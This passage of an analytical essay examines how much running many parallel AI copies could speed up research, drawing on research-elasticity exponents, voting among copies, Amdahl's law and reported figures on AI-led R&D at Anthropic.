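We can therefore estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from long-run growth, but not λ itself, so many studies assume a value for λ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses λ = 1 for its main results and 0.75 as a check. *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.5, based on studies of patents, for the closely related response of a firm's innovations to its research spending. That figure leaves out what other firms learn from the innovations and the work that rival firms duplicate.

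Some models of AI progress apply the same exponent to AI researchers. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson uses 0.7 as his default, so a hundredfold increase in research effort produces 25 times the output. The choice of exponent matters a great deal when N is large. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies the output of 10,000 copies by ten.

Speeding up researchers, unlike adding more of them, carries no penalty for duplication. If every researcher works s times as fast and nothing else holds them up, discoveries come s times as fast, so one copy running ten times as fast gets more done than ten copies at normal speed. To match a fivefold speedup, a company would need 25 times as many workers at λ = 0.5 and about 8.5 times as many at λ = 0.75. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that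 research labor would have to be five times faster to double the overall rate of AI progress, and that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies it would have to be about eight times faster.

The human estimates could be too low or too high for copies. A growing field often hires less able people, while every copy is equally able. Rival human teams also duplicate work because they keep it secret, whereas one operator can assign each copy a different question. But human researchers differ in training and taste, and they try different approaches without being told to. Copies often repeat the same approach, as they did in repeated AutoformBench proofs, which used near-identical arguments. If copies choose their own questions, they may duplicate more work than people do.

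Returns to spending on a task may also flatten faster for a single agent than for a person. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, describes this pattern on most tasks today, but this is one researcher's judgment, and the accompanying curves are illustrations.

### Collective superintelligence and a country of geniuses

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a collective superintelligence, a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. He expects such a group to be best at problems that split into parts, where its members can solve the parts in parallel and check each solution separately. Software minds would have further advantages because an operator can copy them at will and the copies can share memories and goals.

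In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei imagines a model better than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of instances that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The instances could take on separate tasks or cooperate on one. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The most impressive result for this view fits Bostrom's description closely. Anchan and Sen describe a system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a puzzle of a million steps, the Towers of Hanoi, without an error. Each step went to fresh copies, which voted until one answer was ahead by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the right answer wins with probability

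$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

Suppose p, the chance that a copy gets a step right, is 0.99 at every step. One copy has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. If copies vote on each step until one answer leads by k = 3 votes, the chance is about 36%. With k = 4 it is about 99%, and each step takes roughly four votes, or four times the computation of a single copy. The calculation requires every step to be easy, because the whole task would fail if the model usually got even one step wrong. A short conventional program also solves this puzzle, and most research doesn't divide into a million easy steps.

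Speed is the best-supported of the claimed advantages. Copies working on separate jobs finish them sooner than one instance would, whatever weaknesses the copies have. Even on a single question, a vote among copies can be faster than one long chain of thought.

Shared knowledge is a more doubtful advantage. Copies need no training to catch up with one another, but a second copy knows nothing that the first doesn't. On FrontierMath, the runs that added the most new solutions came from ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web. New information seems to help more than another copy with the same knowledge. Amodei suggests that an operator could train some instances for particular specialties. This would address the problem, but those instances would have different weights and would no longer be copies in the sense used here.

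Parallel search works as claimed when a checker exists, though the coverage curves show diminishing returns. It adds less when a single agent can use the checker itself, as in AutoformBench.

The reasons to expect only a small advantage are shared blind spots, fallible selection and coordination overhead. Shared blind spots do the most damage when copies vote on one question or judge each other's work. When each copy has its own job, shared blind spots don't lower the average result, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 people each review 100 contracts, one careless reader spoils 100 reviews, whereas 100 copies may misread the same clause in all 10,000 contracts.

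Fallible selection limits the gains from extra runs on realistic tasks. Li, Ming and colleagues' agents produced right answers in their extra runs but could not pick them out. This limit is less severe where a trained judge or good tests exist. Coordination hurts most on tasks whose steps depend on one another, as in PlanCraft, and hurts little on jobs that need no messages.

Amodei also forecasts a speedup far smaller than the number of instances. He expects millions of fast instances to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He attributes the difference to the time experiments take, missing data, the inherent complexity of some problems, and human institutions. These limits would apply even if the copies were perfectly varied and never duplicated work.

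### What large deployments show

The clearest way to measure how running more copies affects research would be to give the same model the same questions with different numbers of agents. Companies have published figures on their large deployments, but these come from other comparisons.

In one experiment, nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The result doesn't show how much of the agents' advantage came from having nine of them instead of one.

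Anthropic's own deployment is much larger. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic rated its AI research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

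The 26% figure measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic derived it from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work.

Anthropic estimates a much smaller effect on overall progress than the number of agents might suggest. Redwood Research quotes it as saying that doubling the overall rate of progress through higher staff productivity would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift than it had observed. Redwood's author interprets this as requiring labor to be about 40 times faster, which he thinks is far too high. If five times faster is enough, either the real gain was smaller than the fourfold gain in the title of his post, or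 progress was already closer to doubling than Anthropic believed.

A low figure would be compatible with very productive agents. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the consequence. If copies can divide only a share f of the work among themselves, N of them speed up the whole by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/N}$$

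If people must do 10% of the work on a project, 100 copies make the project about 9 times faster, and no number of copies can make it more than 10 times faster. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, concerns the speed of a fixed project, so it applies even when λ is 1.

The exponent λ can't be calculated from the count of agents and the estimate of progress. Anthropic's estimate concerned the effect of its Mythos model on staff, while the count is from August and covers agents that people had assigned to many different tasks. Over any period, the company also changed its models, its tools and the computation available for experiments. Estimating λ requires the growth in total research effort, including people and the agents already running, rather than the ratio of 30,000 agents to one. Doubling the rate of discovery would take four times the total effort at λ = 0.5 and about 2.5 times at λ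 = 0.75.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks measure what AI systems can do but can't measure how much those systems speed up AI development.
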